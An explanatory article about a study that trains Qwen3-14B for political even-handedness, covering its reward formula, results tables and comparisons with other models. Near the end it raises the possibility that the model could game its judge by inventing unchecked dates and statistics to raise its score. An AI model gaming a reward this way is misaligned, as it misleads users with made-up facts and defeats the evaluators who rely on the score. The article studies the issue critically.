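Phan and colleagues tested how training for political balance affects a model. They began with 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and made the same requests about both, such as asking for an argument that each is bad. A judge model scored whether the two answers had similar tone and framing, and whether each gave the user what they had asked for. Both scores are necessary because a model can seem balanced by hedging about everything, or seem helpful by adopting whatever slant the user wants.

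They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a political position or figure was, and the model earned rewards for direct, well-supported answers. The other half asked about a topic in general. For these, the judge compared the answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example:

reward = balance × substance

An answer scored 4 points for balance if it fell midway between the examples, 2 if it slanted slightly and 1 if it slanted strongly. It scored 3 for substance if it reached a real conclusion, 1 if it sat on the fence and 0 if it was broken or merely descriptive. The two scores were multiplied, so a balanced answer with a real conclusion earned 12, a slightly slanted one 6, and balanced fence-sitting only 4. This discourages evasion, which is the easiest way to look neutral.

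| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tone and framing | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness on paired requests | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on a separate test by Anthropic | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on that test | 4% | 0% |

The trained model had a higher average on the first two measures than every leading model in the comparison, and it still ranked first when each of three other models was the judge. Instructing a model to be even-handed worked less well. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness, its tone score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

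On the same measures, Grok's average rose from 54.4% for Grok 3 to 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, then fell to 48.4% for Grok 4.3. OpenAI's average also swung widely between versions, falling from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 43.0% for GPT-5.2 before recovering to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. On Anthropic's test, however, Grok 4.3 scored 53%, well below DeepSeek V4 Pro's 82% and GPT-5.5's 90%.

Political fine-tuning can therefore make a model less evasive, whereas Chinese controls have usually made models refuse or repeat an official line. It is less clear that the training left Qwen's truthfulness and capability intact. Phan and colleagues say that the training preserves helpfulness, but they measured this on political requests and report no tests of mathematics, coding or factual accuracy. Their judge gives higher scores for specific dates and statistics but is not instructed to check them, so a small model could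 improve its score by inventing some.

Rewarding the midpoint is also risky when the evidence favours one side. Phan and colleagues say that their method leaves consensus positions alone, and their list of manipulation techniques includes false balance, which means giving equal weight to unequal arguments. They could have tested whether the trained model still states inconvenient facts plainly by asking it questions like Timoneda's on climate change.

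The training also affected choices that it did not cover. In a test of trade-offs between lives, the original Qwen's choices implied that white people's lives were worth, on average, about 38 times as much as those of other racial groups. After training, the factor was about 3. The model's preferences between American policies also moved towards the centre, though they stayed on the Democratic side. Training on about 1,000 political prompts was enough to change these other judgements, which makes it more plausible that political censorship could also affect behaviour outside the censored topics. Running MASK on Qwen3-14B before and after this training would show whether its honesty had also changed.
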